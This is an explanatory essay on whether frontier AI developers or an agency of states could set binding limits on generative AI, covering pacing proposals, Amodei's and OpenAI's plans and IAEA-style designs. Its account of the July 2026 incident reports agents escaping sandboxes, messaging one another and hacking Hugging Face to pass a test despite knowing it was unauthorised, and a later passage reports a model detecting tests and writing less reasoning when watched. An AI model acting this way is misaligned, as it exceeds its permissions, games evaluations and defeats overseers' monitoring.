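# Could the large AI companies set binding limits on generative AI together? The arguments and the precedents

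## What the question asks, and what would make a limit binding

Generative AI models produce text, code, images, audio or actions, such as running a program or filling in a web page. The few companies that train such models at or near the most capable level are known as frontier developers. The question is whether these companies could, as a worldwide group, set binding limits on their own technology, or whether only states, or a body that includes states, could do so. The answer depends on what the limits cover and what happens to a company that breaks them.

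In December 2026, the very top of the field is largely a contest among three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, according to Gul's *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (2026). All three released new flagship models within a ten-day period in November (TecAdmin, *November 2026 AI Models*, 2026). Elon Musk's xAI, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia also build their own models. In China, by contrast, Gul counts dozens of companies with competitive models, from giants such as Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent to DeepSeek, which grew out of a hedge fund's side project, and Meituan, a food-delivery company that entered the field only in June 2026.

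China is also a major force in open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, so the developer cannot recall them. In September, Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reported an estimate by Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about 4.4 months. Mozilla advocates open models and so has an interest in reporting a small gap, but the research group Epoch AI had also put it at four months. (The largest open-weight models need a lot of hardware to run. Mozilla's set-up for one of them, Kimi K3, lists 64 or more specialised chips.) So three companies might be enough for an agreement on the most capable current models, but if everyone else kept going, it would probably delay the technology by months, not years.

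### The incident of July 2026

Proposals for joint limits existed before an accident at OpenAI in July 2026 made them urgent and moved them from theory into policy. For instance, *Coordinated pausing*, by Alaga and Schuett, sets out a scheme in which developers test their models for dangerous capabilities and pause together when a model fails.

OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could break into software. It ran them with reduced safeguards inside sandboxes, isolated virtual computers meant to keep a model away from the outside world. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI's own account, reports that AI agents (copies of the models working through long tasks on their own) found ways to reach the internet and leave one another messages. They shared discoveries and divided up the work. Around 10 July they began breaking into the systems of Hugging Face,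 a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for material that would help them pass the test. Some agents wrote in their reasoning that this was probably unauthorised but continued anyway; a few declined to take part. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that OpenAI's models had never solved, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another were among those 198.

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. Metz reports in *AI models breached Hugging Face's system during capability test* that the company attributed the entire attack to an autonomous system of AI agents. OpenAI's own monitoring did not flag the intrusion until 19 July, although one of its teams had noticed early signs in late May. The agents obtained a limited amount of private data, and OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data. OpenAI nonetheless called the incident a "warning shot" and paused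 part of the training of its newest models. In late August it was still holding back its largest planned training run.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called in September for the whole industry to slow down. His *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) gives two reasons. One is the incident, and the other is that AI now does a growing share of the work of building the next AI, known as recursive self-improvement.

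### Three kinds of limit

Some proposed limits restrict what a model may produce and what people may use it for. The clearest example is a ban on AI help with biological weapons, which The Indian Express lists among the narrow international agreements Amodei would start with. Under such a rule, a company could build and sell any model that refuses certain requests.

Other limits govern which models a company releases, and to whom. In November, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*, OpenAI restricted GPT-6 Cyber, a model that had found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in Firefox, to security customers it had approved. Limits on release and limits on use can partly replace each other. According to TecAdmin, Anthropic sells one underlying model as both Claude Fable 5.2, which is on general sale with its safeguards in place, and Claude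 Mythos 5.2, which has fewer safeguards and goes mainly to organisations that pass Anthropic's vetting.

Other limits apply to development itself, to how fast companies raise capabilities and by what means. One example is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, which Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, put among five principles for legislation in November. The law firm Holland & Knight says developers could agree to restrict the amount of computing in a training run, the structure of the run, and the use of AI to improve AI. It also describes capability checkpoints. For example, if a model could break into software on its own at a certain success rate, its developer would have to show that the model reliably does what the developer intends before taking it any further. An agreement among frontier developers to limit their speed so that safety work can keep up is usually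 called a pacing agreement.

People who endorse "pacing" do not always mean the same kind of limit. Musk backed Amodei's call and then added, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Such a limit on release would not have prevented the accident in July, because OpenAI never meant to release the model behind most of the intrusion. Nobody had asked that model to attack Hugging Face. A rule about conduct inside the company might have helped, because OpenAI found afterwards that the software and standing instructions that surround its models in ChatGPT could cut their tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. It had not used them in the test. Outsiders can try out a released model but cannot watch a training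 run, so the limits that bear most directly on an accident like this one are also the hardest to check.

### What can stand behind a rule

A limit is binding here if breaking it brings a consequence that the company cannot avoid by changing its mind or leaving. In August, while OpenAI's training was on hold, Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared the industry to a motor race under a yellow flag, when drivers must slow down and may not overtake. Stewards penalise drivers who break that rule, but Siegler noted that the AI industry had no formal agreement to slow down. OpenAI had stopped by choice, and on 17 November it released a new flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra.

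Rules get their force from several places, here roughly from the weakest to the strongest.

| What stands behind the rule | Who can enforce it | What a breach costs the company |
|---|---|---|
| Reputation | Customers, staff, recruits, the press | Goodwill, perhaps some sales and hires |
| Contract | The other party, through a court or arbitrator | Damages, or an order to perform |
| Membership with expulsion | The other members | Whatever membership was worth |
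| Conditions set by insurers or suppliers | The insurer, chip maker or cloud company | Insurance cover, chips or computing time |
| National statute | That country's regulators, prosecutors and courts | Fines, a blocked release, in serious cases prison for managers |
| Treaty carried out through national law | The same national authorities, under pressure from other states | The penalties in the national law |

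The most recent joint promise by American developers is backed only by their reputations. On 29 September 2026, executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord at the White House that calls for internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and a supervising committee of the board. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reported that the accord is not legally enforceable, though President Trump called it "morally binding". Signing was voluntary, and Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign.

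Reputation does have some influence on companies. Amodei writes that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down about the Anthropic practices that persuaded them to join, and that those companies then become much more interested in the practices. He considers such effects very strong. However, the evidence is his own impression, and the mechanism can work only for practices that recruits can see from outside.

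A contract is firmer, because the injured party can sue. But usually nobody else can, and if all the signatories come to regret a limit, they can cancel it together. A contract between rivals may also be illegal, and courts generally do not enforce illegal agreements. Holland & Knight warns that a court could treat a promise to slow development as an agreement among competitors to restrict output, which American competition law forbids. A developer can give an outside evaluator access to its systems without this problem, because that requires no agreement with competitors.

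Companies could also form a consortium, a standing group with common rules, and expel any member that breaks them. Siegler mentions a plan by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, for a standards body that would test frontier models across the industry. If customers or governments required such a body's approval, a company that lost it would lose sales. Otherwise, expulsion would do the company little harm.

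Suppliers have more to withhold. Nvidia, a major maker of AI chips, could in principle refuse to sell to a company that broke an agreed limit. But it would lose revenue by doing so, and its leverage is shrinking. *AI in 2026* (Shivam, 2026) reports that Google, Microsoft and Meta are all developing chips to depend less on outside suppliers, and that Google now has nearly 100 outside customers for its own. Gul notes that Meituan trained its LongCat 2.0 model entirely on Chinese chips. Insurers probably have even less leverage than suppliers, at least over a company rich enough to cover its own losses.

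Unlike all of these, national law can bind a company that has not agreed to it. It can also create powers that no contract partner has. One design, from an essay that Amodei published in June, borrows from American aviation regulation. As *Dario Amodei Proposes Sweeping AI Policy Framework Across Five Fronts* (2026) summarizes it, any model above a set threshold of computing would have to undergo third-party testing, and the government could block an unsafe release. A statute has limited reach outside the country that passed it, though courts can have some effect on foreign companies that want customers there. According to Gul, the Chinese company ByteDance paused the worldwide rollout of its video model Seedance earlier in 2026 after major Hollywood studios threatened legal action. Such a threat would do little about an open-weight model that people in other countries had already downloaded.

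### How a treaty reaches a company

Treaties bind states, and companies such as OpenAI and Alibaba cannot join them. For a treaty to limit what a company does, the company's government must accept the treaty and then put its content into national law, normally by passing a statute that names a regulator and sets penalties. In some countries, national courts can also apply certain treaty provisions directly. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, requires each member state to make the acts it prohibits crimes under that state's own law, so a chemical company that commits one can be prosecuted by its country but not by the treaty's organisation in The Hague.

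A government can therefore sign a treaty and then pass a weak law or never apply a good one. Other states can protest or retaliate against that government, but they have no direct way to fine the company. The treaty then binds the company less than a decent contract would, so the table's order is only rough. More ambitious designs also depend on national law. The Toda Peace Institute's *the limits of a coalition of democracies* proposes an international body with authority to certify the most dangerous AI systems and, where necessary, restrict them. The body's decisions would stop a release only in countries whose own law gave them that effect.

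A treaty can add to a statute by leaving companies fewer places to escape strict rules. A company gains little by moving to a country that has the same rules, and a government that fears falling behind has some assurance that its rivals have accepted the same limit.

### The four positions

Supporters of a compact among companies argue that laws take time while AI advances quickly, so the developers should agree on limits among themselves and let outside evaluators check them. Supporters of an agency of states want governments to set the limits and create an inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Supporters of a joint body would give seats to both, because states have the power to enforce a rule and companies have most of the technical knowledge needed to write one. Opponents reject all three, some because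 they expect the biggest companies to shape the rules in their own favour, and others because they see AI as a contest between nations. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump expressed this second view when he turned down the call to slow development, saying "whoever wins AI wins".

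## The case for companies binding themselves

The argument for a compact among companies starts from the competitive pressure that their own employees have described. On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion, staff of the leading developers published a statement called *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. Society might need "the option to buy time", they wrote, but every company and country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reported the first signatures, and Fist and Khan later counted more than 1,300, from every American frontier developer. Amodei signed,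 as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes this pressure as a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two companies would both rather slow down together than both race. Each still does best if it races while the other slows, and worst if it slows alone. So each races, whatever it expects the other to do, and both end up with the outcome they liked less. An agreement can prevent this only if a company would lose more by breaking it than it would gain by racing.

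The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing. They did not ask for a compact among companies, or for anyone to slow down yet. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, went further in a personal comment, saying he wanted the labs to start designing such mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved. Amodei made the best-known attempt at this six weeks later.

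### What the extra time is for

A 2023 open letter, which Musk signed, called for a pause in AI development. Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the idea "made little sense back then", because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world and were not capable of much deception, cheating or hacking. He compares studying their alignment (whether a model reliably does what its developers intend) to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

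The models of 2026 can do all of these things, so researchers can study their failures and test remedies. Amodei thinks that an extra year or two before models reach "critical levels of capability" could greatly reduce the risk, if developers spend the time on alignment. He also wants them to use it for interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), testing, and more careful day-to-day operations. He considers this urgent because he worries that within six to twelve months, a swarm of agents as badly behaved as the one in July but more capable might be able to take over much of the internet. He gives no calculation to support this timeline.

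The argument about 2023 holds for laboratory work but is weaker for institutions. According to the staff statement, the world lacks the governance tools to pace AI, and work on those tools could have started without a 2026 model. Amodei writes in his June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, that the first government measures are already "at least a year out of step" with the technology. Three more years of preparation would presumably have helped.

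### The three steps

Amodei's plan begins with embedded evaluators, outside assessors who have ongoing, employee-like access to a developer's systems and staff. They come first because companies that cannot check what their rivals are doing have little reason to believe their rivals' promises. Anthropic immediately committed to this step, and Amodei called on governments to require it of the other developers.

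In the second step, frontier developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Parts of this would need government help, perhaps including a waiver of competition law.

In the third step, the United States and other democracies would try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, above all China's. The steps need not happen strictly in this order. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes four levels of ambition for these agreements. The lowest is a ban on AI help with biological weapons. In between are testing before release and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, which Amodei models on SALT, the American-Soviet talks that capped numbers of missiles. The highest is a full pause, which Amodei thinks unlikely because compliance would be so hard to check.

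On its own, the second step, a compact among American companies, could use up their whole lead over Chinese developers and still gain less time than Amodei wants. He would like a year or two, but he estimates that the lead is at best six to twelve months, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. He also does not want American companies to slow down while Chinese companies are free to catch up. His answer, according to The Indian Express, is to widen the lead over the next three to five years through export controls on chips, action against smuggling, and protection against the theft and copying of models. Companies can guard their own models, but only governments can control exports, so even this plan, the leading case for action by companies, depends on states for much of its effect.

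### What the companies could limit together

The capability checkpoints in Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* are conditional stops. The companies agree in advance on a dangerous ability, a test for it, the score at which a model counts as having it, and what the developer must then show before training the model further or releasing it. If a model scores below that threshold, its developer can continue as before. A developer that does its safety work early might hardly have to wait, which gives it a reason to do that work.

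A cap on computing treats all developers alike, however careful they are. It is attractive because chips and arithmetic operations are easier to count than danger is to measure. But developers keep getting more capability from the same amount of computing, so a fixed cap allows more capable AI over time, and Amodei concedes that limits on inputs may be "gameable". By November he preferred capability thresholds. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* also defines pacing by capability, as controlling when developers in a given jurisdiction build AI above a specified level.

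Checkpoints are only as good as their tests, which may not show whether a model is safe. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* describes a recent example, the safety testing of OpenAI's Astra model. About half the time, the model could tell that it was being tested, so its good behaviour was weak evidence of safety. When it was told that someone was reading its written reasoning, it wrote much less of it. The testers told OpenAI that they could not determine whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it. Under a checkpoint, someone would have had to decide beforehand whether an inconclusive result counted as a pass.

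The companies would also need a common measure of capability. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman proposed one. They want developers to limit how far AI surpasses people, raise the limit as safety methods improve, and show that they have adequate safeguards before crossing each threshold. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that they would measure capability partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text (lower is better), which OpenAI calls its closest approximation to a model's IQ. The first threshold would focus on whether people can still monitor what a model is doing.

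Perplexity's advantage is that every developer can compute this single number, provided they all use the same text. But it is a general score and does not directly show whether a model can break into a bank, so the companies would still need specific tests. OpenAI proposes using other evaluations alongside it.

### What the other chief executives endorsed

Amodei published his first essay on Saturday, 12 September. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that within nine hours the four biggest labs had endorsed a slower pace. Their leaders' words committed them to rather less than that suggests.

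Altman had already said in July that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development". Now he agreed with Amodei and promised that OpenAI would admit independent evaluators too. The next day, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*, he wrote that OpenAI would welcome federal safety requirements but did not need "to wait for an anti-trust exemption or legislation" before starting. He hoped that other companies would learn from OpenAI's approaches and propose their own, and that this would lead to shared standards. He was describing companies acting in parallel, each deciding for itself. He did not say how much OpenAI would slow down or what would happen if it later decided not to.

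Musk's entire endorsement was "Dario is right." Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that he outlined no policy with it. He did reshare a July interview in which he suggested that competitors get early access to one another's models to check for security risks before release. Such a review might catch a dangerous product, but it would not slow the training of the next one. The proposal fits his later remark that research was unlikely to slow.

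Hassabis, of Google DeepMind, called the essay the "right path forward" and linked it to his own plan for a standards body, according to Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes*. The body would test models and could eventually coordinate a slowdown if the risks became severe. Of the three responses, this comes closest to a consortium with power over its members, but he did not say how severe the risks would have to be.

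Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, also backed independent auditors and wanted mechanisms "to make this more than just talk". He added that a handful of entities must not control the frontier. That view poses a difficulty for any plan whose main appeal is that so few companies could agree to it.

The White House accord at the end of September took up outside auditing but set no limit on speed.

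### Part 2, and the turn to law

Amodei published his second essay on 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading and a few hours before OpenAI's proposal appeared. It sets out five principles for a federal law that would cover only frontier developers, and describes what Anthropic was doing in the meantime. The table follows Diario TI's summary and mentions METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

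| Principle | What the law would require | What Anthropic does now |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | An assessment whenever a developer starts to train a new frontier model or to use one internally, and reports of serious incidents | Publishes risk reports |
| Testing and auditing | Tests by government agencies or licensed outsiders; regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use | Works with METR and the British AI security institute, among others |
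| Embedded evaluators | Employee-like access at every frontier developer | Gives evaluators such access |
| Speed limit on self-improvement | A wait of 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend, before a much more capable model may help build its successors | Waits 14 days |
| Pacing | A block on models that pass set capability thresholds without matching gains in safety | Has put off its next large training run by at least six weeks |

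The speed limit depends on distinguishing between using AI as an aid and leaving the work to it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June, defines recursive self-improvement as the point at which an AI system could design and develop its own successor fully autonomously, and adds that "we are not there yet". Under Amodei's law, developers could still use AI as an assistant. But whenever a new model was much more capable, they would have to wait two or three months before using it to work on its successors, except for safety work.

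Anthropic is delaying the start of pretraining, the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities, from November to January. Amodei says that no incident prompted the delay. The company has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, with more than 100 others to follow, and has fixed over 18,000 internal security problems. Smaller research projects continue and will make up for part of the delay, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Amodei calls these steps experiments, and none of them is a binding limit, since Anthropic can end them when it likes.

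They are also small. After Amodei's first essay, the mathematician Olle Häggström compared him to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who proposes to slow from 90 km/h to 50. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), written after the second essay, Häggström puts the new speed at about 85. He assumes for the sake of argument that six more generations of models will follow once self-improvement takes off. A voluntary wait of fourteen days for each would total twelve weeks. On the same assumption, the wait that Amodei wants in law would total twelve to eighteen months, close to the year or two he hopes to gain. (Both totals are upper limits, because work that does not use the newest model could continue in the meantime.) The proposed law is therefore roughly in proportion to the danger Amodei describes, but the voluntary version falls well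 short.

Outsiders cannot easily confirm voluntary limits either. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, and that the company alone decides when its safety work is good enough to resume. But Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in the securities filing for its share offering in October. A false statement there carries legal risk, so the critic accepts that something was delayed.

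Amodei supported government regulation, not just self-regulation, well before November. He asked the US Senate for testing and auditing rules in 2023. In his June essay he explains that Anthropic then settled for transparency laws, such as California's SB 53, because nobody yet knew what form the risks would take and a detailed statute might have missed them. By June he thought the risks were clear enough for binding rules. In his September essay he called regulation the most effective way to pace, since it "covers even those who are unwilling to cooperate voluntarily", in a passage that The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* quotes. He wanted voluntary cooperation alongside regulation because "passing laws can take time".

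Amodei's second essay, in November, added detail and a blunter reason for binding rules. One company that ignores the rules can endanger everybody, so good conduct by the others is not enough. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* quotes Amodei as saying that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws, and companies to remain liable for harm even when they have complied. Anthropic's lobbying may not match his position on state laws. Diario TI cites a TechCrunch report about a draft Anthropic bill that came to light in October and would have overridden them.

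OpenAI makes the purer case for companies binding themselves. Its proposal relies on standards that developers agree among themselves and gives government no specific role, as Diario TI notes. Altman and Brockman argue that common standards would keep careful developers from losing ground to careless ones, which is true if everyone keeps to them. No regulator would enforce the standards, so customers, suppliers or the other companies would have to penalize a developer that trained past a threshold.

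### What the argument assumes

The case for companies binding themselves assumes that there are few enough parties for an agreement to be practical. Three companies lead the field, and their chiefs endorsed a slower pace in a single day. But Amodei himself writes in Part 2 that there are "a sizable number of actors that can build powerful AI", and these include Chinese developers with open-weight models. The section on Washington and Beijing discusses whether an agreement could hold without them.

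The case also assumes that companies know things regulators do not. In his June essay, Amodei grants that regulators often lack the information to weigh complicated trade-offs, and that a technology's effects are often hard to foresee until it is too late to manage them easily. Developers run the models every day and can pool what they learn. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists joint safety testing, shared information and shared resources among the benefits of voluntary coordination. But developers' knowledge has gaps, as OpenAI found in July when its monitoring missed an intrusion by its own agents for more than a week. Companies that know how to write a rule may still be unwilling to enforce it against themselves. Their expertise supports giving them a seat in a joint body with states at least as well as it supports a compact without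 states.

The strongest premise is probably that companies can act faster than legislatures. Amodei compares legislatures to Treebeard, the slow-talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings*, and warns that AI could be transformed in the several years Congress may take to act. Anthropic accepted embedded evaluators on the day of the first essay, and Altman followed within hours. But these were separate promises, and agreeing on a joint limit takes longer. Eleven weeks later, OpenAI was still proposing where common thresholds might start. A later section examines what earlier joint promises have delivered.

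A further premise is that a disaster at one company would hurt them all. Amodei urges every frontier developer to behave as if the Hugging Face incident had been its own. If the shared loss is large enough, the companies are no longer in a prisoner's dilemma. The New Indian Express describes a model of a two-player race, from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, that includes a situation called Trust, in which both players would prefer to pause but each fears that the other will carry on. If companies were in that situation, binding themselves would be much easier, since evaluators who could reassure each side might be enough without heavy penalties. But a company that thinks disaster unlikely, or expects a rival to cause it anyway, still gains by racing. The section on why companies might stay out or leave discusses which of these describes the actual developers.

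The last premise, the "race to the top", needs no agreement between companies. Amodei's idea is that one company can set an example and market-like pressures will lead the others to follow. He describes recruits as one channel for this pressure. Rivals can also adopt safety methods once a company publishes them, and detailed risk reports help the public judge the whole industry. He admits a tension, because a company's example is more powerful when it leads, but staying in the lead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz thinks this is a bad trade-off, because Anthropic also draws the others into a race towards superintelligence, and he considers even the best practice badly inadequate. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) notes that Anthropic is currently winning the commercial race and asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself.

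There is some evidence for the effect. OpenAI copied the promise of embedded evaluators almost immediately, though that is a much smaller sacrifice than slowing down. Anthropic made a larger one when it held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026, and Amodei says it probably lost much of a lead of several months as a result. OpenAI's restriction of GPT-6 Cyber is weaker evidence, because the company may have had reasons of its own, and a restricted product still earns money. The companies' record on earlier promises is directly relevant to a harder test, which is whether they have kept a shared promise after they began losing customers because of it.

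## The case for an agency of states on the model of the IAEA

Supporters of an agency of states agree that competition keeps developers from slowing down, and conclude that somebody outside the competition has to set the limits. Some of their best evidence comes from the developers' leaders. In *Built for broad benefit* (2026), Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, call the incentives of commercial and national competition "hard to escape". According to Semafor's *OpenAI files for IPO amid intensifying AI race*, Amodei and Hassabis have both said that a slower pace would be safer but that they could not slow down alone.

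Unlike a consortium, a state can forbid training without a licence, search offices, and stop chips at the border. The largest developers are big enough to ignore private penalties, but their size also makes them easy for a state to find. Belfield (2024) estimated in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that by 2030 the largest training run could need tens of millions of chips and five gigawatts of power, as much as a city of a million people uses. No developer could hide a data centre of that size or move it abroad quickly.

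Governments also have secret knowledge of how weapons work that developers lack, and judging whether a model would help someone build a weapon can require that knowledge. OpenAI has asked for government researchers to test the most advanced models in a classified setting, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026).

Another argument concerns who has the right to decide. Chesterman and Hall (2026), who both sat on the UN's advisory body on AI, argue in *We can’t wait for an AI crisis before taking action* that a few companies cannot define the public interest for everybody else. Countries that build no frontier models will still see AI change their jobs, schools and hospitals, and they want a say in the rules.

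Regulation by one government may not be enough, because people can use a model far from the country where a company trained it. Belfield also fears "compute havens", which would attract AI developers as tax havens attract money. An agency could check whether each country applies the common rules.

### How the proposal developed

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) dates from 1957. The idea of copying it for AI spread in mid-2023, and Belfield counts the Pope and the UN Secretary-General among its supporters at the time. In an early version, OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Altman, Brockman and their colleague Ilya Sutskever proposed an international authority over every project above some threshold of capability or computing power. It could inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards, and restrict how widely they deployed a model.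 Projects below the threshold would need no licence. Companies could adopt parts of the scheme voluntarily, and countries could then put it into law.

The same text suggests that the leading developers agree on a maximum yearly growth in capability, backed by the new organisation. This is essentially the pacing agreement of 2026, but proposed three years earlier and with a body to enforce it.

OpenAI has returned to the idea repeatedly in 2026, but the powers it has in mind keep changing. In February, Altman spoke at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. AFP's *OpenAI's Altman says world 'urgently' needs AI regulation* (2026) led with his call for regulation. But according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Keynote-Sam Altman* (2026), he spent much of the speech arguing for spreading AI widely and against concentrating control of it, and raised regulation only near the end, as a qualification.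 He said that the world "may need something like the IAEA", able to react quickly as circumstances change, but did not say whom it would inspect or what it could forbid.

On 13 May, hours before Trump's summit with Xi Jinping, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, told reporters that the company would support a body led by the United States with China as a member. He said it could be built by linking the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation with the AI safety institutes of other countries. Claims Journal adds that White House officials had earlier signalled they would reject worldwide governance of AI.

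In June, Altman and Pachocki gave the organisation a more ambitious purpose, to let the world slow frontier development when necessary. Nine days later, Altman raised the idea of an international forum over lunch with the G7 leaders, as Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026) reports. He then described it in the Financial Times. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) quotes him as saying that it would guard against commercial pressures that lead to "unsafe racing". The forum would set standards, analyse risks, and make AI available to countries and companies that follow the rules. Altman cited the IAEA as one of his models, but the passages SiliconANGLE quotes mention no inspectors, and the only sanction they imply is losing access to the technology.

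By September, OpenAI was again asking for more. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, called for mandatory American rules and compatible international standards on when development should slow or stop. *OpenAI calls for global US-led coalition on AI safety* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that the company repeated its call for a US-led coalition as the UN General Assembly met. Altman was due to brief the Security Council days later, according to *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards* (Constantin, 2026).

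In October he had not yet committed himself to one approach. Inc. Russia, summarising a report by The Information, describes three futures that he presented to his staff. In one, an agency like the IAEA enforces safety standards. In another, the big laboratories merge or work under a single organisation that resembles CERN, the physics laboratory, and supplies AI models to its member countries. In the third, one developer becomes so powerful through self-improving AI that it can deny computing power to everyone else. OpenAI's leaders meant to choose their position within a year. Their proposal of 30 November still gave governments no specific role.

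### Belfield's agency, and a company that cheats

OpenAI never explained in detail how its agency would work, but Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, set out a detailed design. In it, national regulators deal with the companies, an International AI Agency sets common standards and checks that countries apply them, and an agreement on chips punishes countries that do not. The national rules cover training runs above a certain amount of computing, and in 2024 the usual threshold was 10^26 operations. Belfield prefers a computing threshold because developers often discover what a model can do only after training it.

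In a hypothetical case, a Canadian company called Tern wants to train a model above the threshold, and Canada has signed the treaty that created the agency and written the agency's standards into a statute. Tern must notify the Canadian regulator before it starts. It also submits a safety case, a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe, like those that operators of nuclear power plants prepare. In the strictest version, Tern has to wait for approval. The safety case would include Tern's plans for testing the model, so the regulator could ask about the sandboxes before an accident like the one at OpenAI in July.

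While Tern trains its model, auditors send cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips in the country's large data centres. A chip that is busy with something else responds late, so the auditors can tell that it is in use without learning what it is computing. When the model is finished, government or independent testers examine it, and the regulator can demand more safeguards or block its release.

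If Tern secretly starts another large run on chips that are supposed to be idle, the late answers reveal it. The regulator then halts the run and penalises Tern, as well as the data centre's owner if it was complicit. It can also stop Tern from buying advanced chips in bulk. That may hurt more than a fine, because chips go out of date quickly and a frontier developer needs each new generation.

If Canada ignores the breach, the agency's staff can find out by comparing what Tern and the regulator have published with the results of remote monitoring. Later they might also visit data centres to check that nobody has tampered with the chips. If they find that Canada no longer enforces the standards, the other members stop selling it advanced chips. This would hurt every Canadian developer, so the Canadian government has a strong reason to punish Tern itself. Belfield models this restriction on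 the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which restricts nuclear exports to countries that do not comply with IAEA safeguards.

The threat works only if the sellers act together, and Belfield thinks they could because there are so few of them. Many of the steps in making advanced chips are each controlled by one to three companies, located in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. By comparison, each type of nuclear equipment under export control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Belfield also suggests that future chips could need a regularly renewed digital certificate to keep working, so that whoever issued the certificates could remotely switch off a smuggled batch.

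The design rests on national law. When he wrote in September 2024, an American executive order required developers to report their largest training runs. Trump revoked it in January 2025, and according to Inc. Russia the federal government was still relying on voluntary testing in October 2026. Several American states have passed laws on safety plans and incident reports, but none of these laws requires a licence to train a model.

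Belfield also assumed that progress would keep depending on ever more computing. He conceded that better algorithms would weaken his case, and they also undermine a fixed cap. He expected regulators to raise the threshold over time so that it covered only a few companies. But they might have to lower it to keep catching dangerous models, and that would bring in more companies and make monitoring harder.

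China is the other difficulty, because the United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to it since 2022, and a country that already cannot buy the best chips has little to fear from a threat to withhold them. Belfield answers that his agreement would at least offer China a way to regain access, though he thinks an agency of American allies without China is more likely. He also expected China to need years, if not decades, to replace foreign chips, but Meituan's LongCat 2.0 already casts doubt on that forecast.

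### Certifying countries instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) sets out the other detailed design, an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than deal with developers directly. It would work much like the existing bodies that assess how well governments regulate aviation or fight money laundering. The proposal covers only civilian AI. Two of the report's twelve authors worked at Microsoft, though the report does not necessarily represent their employers' views.

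Under this proposal, Tern would deal only with Canadian officials. It would need a licence as a company and another for each model above a threshold. The suggested threshold is 10^24 operations, a hundredth of Belfield's figure. Tern could rent computing only from licensed data centres, which would have to turn away unlicensed customers and report anyone who trains a frontier model. To train in secret, it would therefore need help from a data centre willing to risk its own licence. If caught, Tern would face penalties under Canadian law and could lose its licence. The proposal also includes new liability rules so that people Tern harmed could sue.

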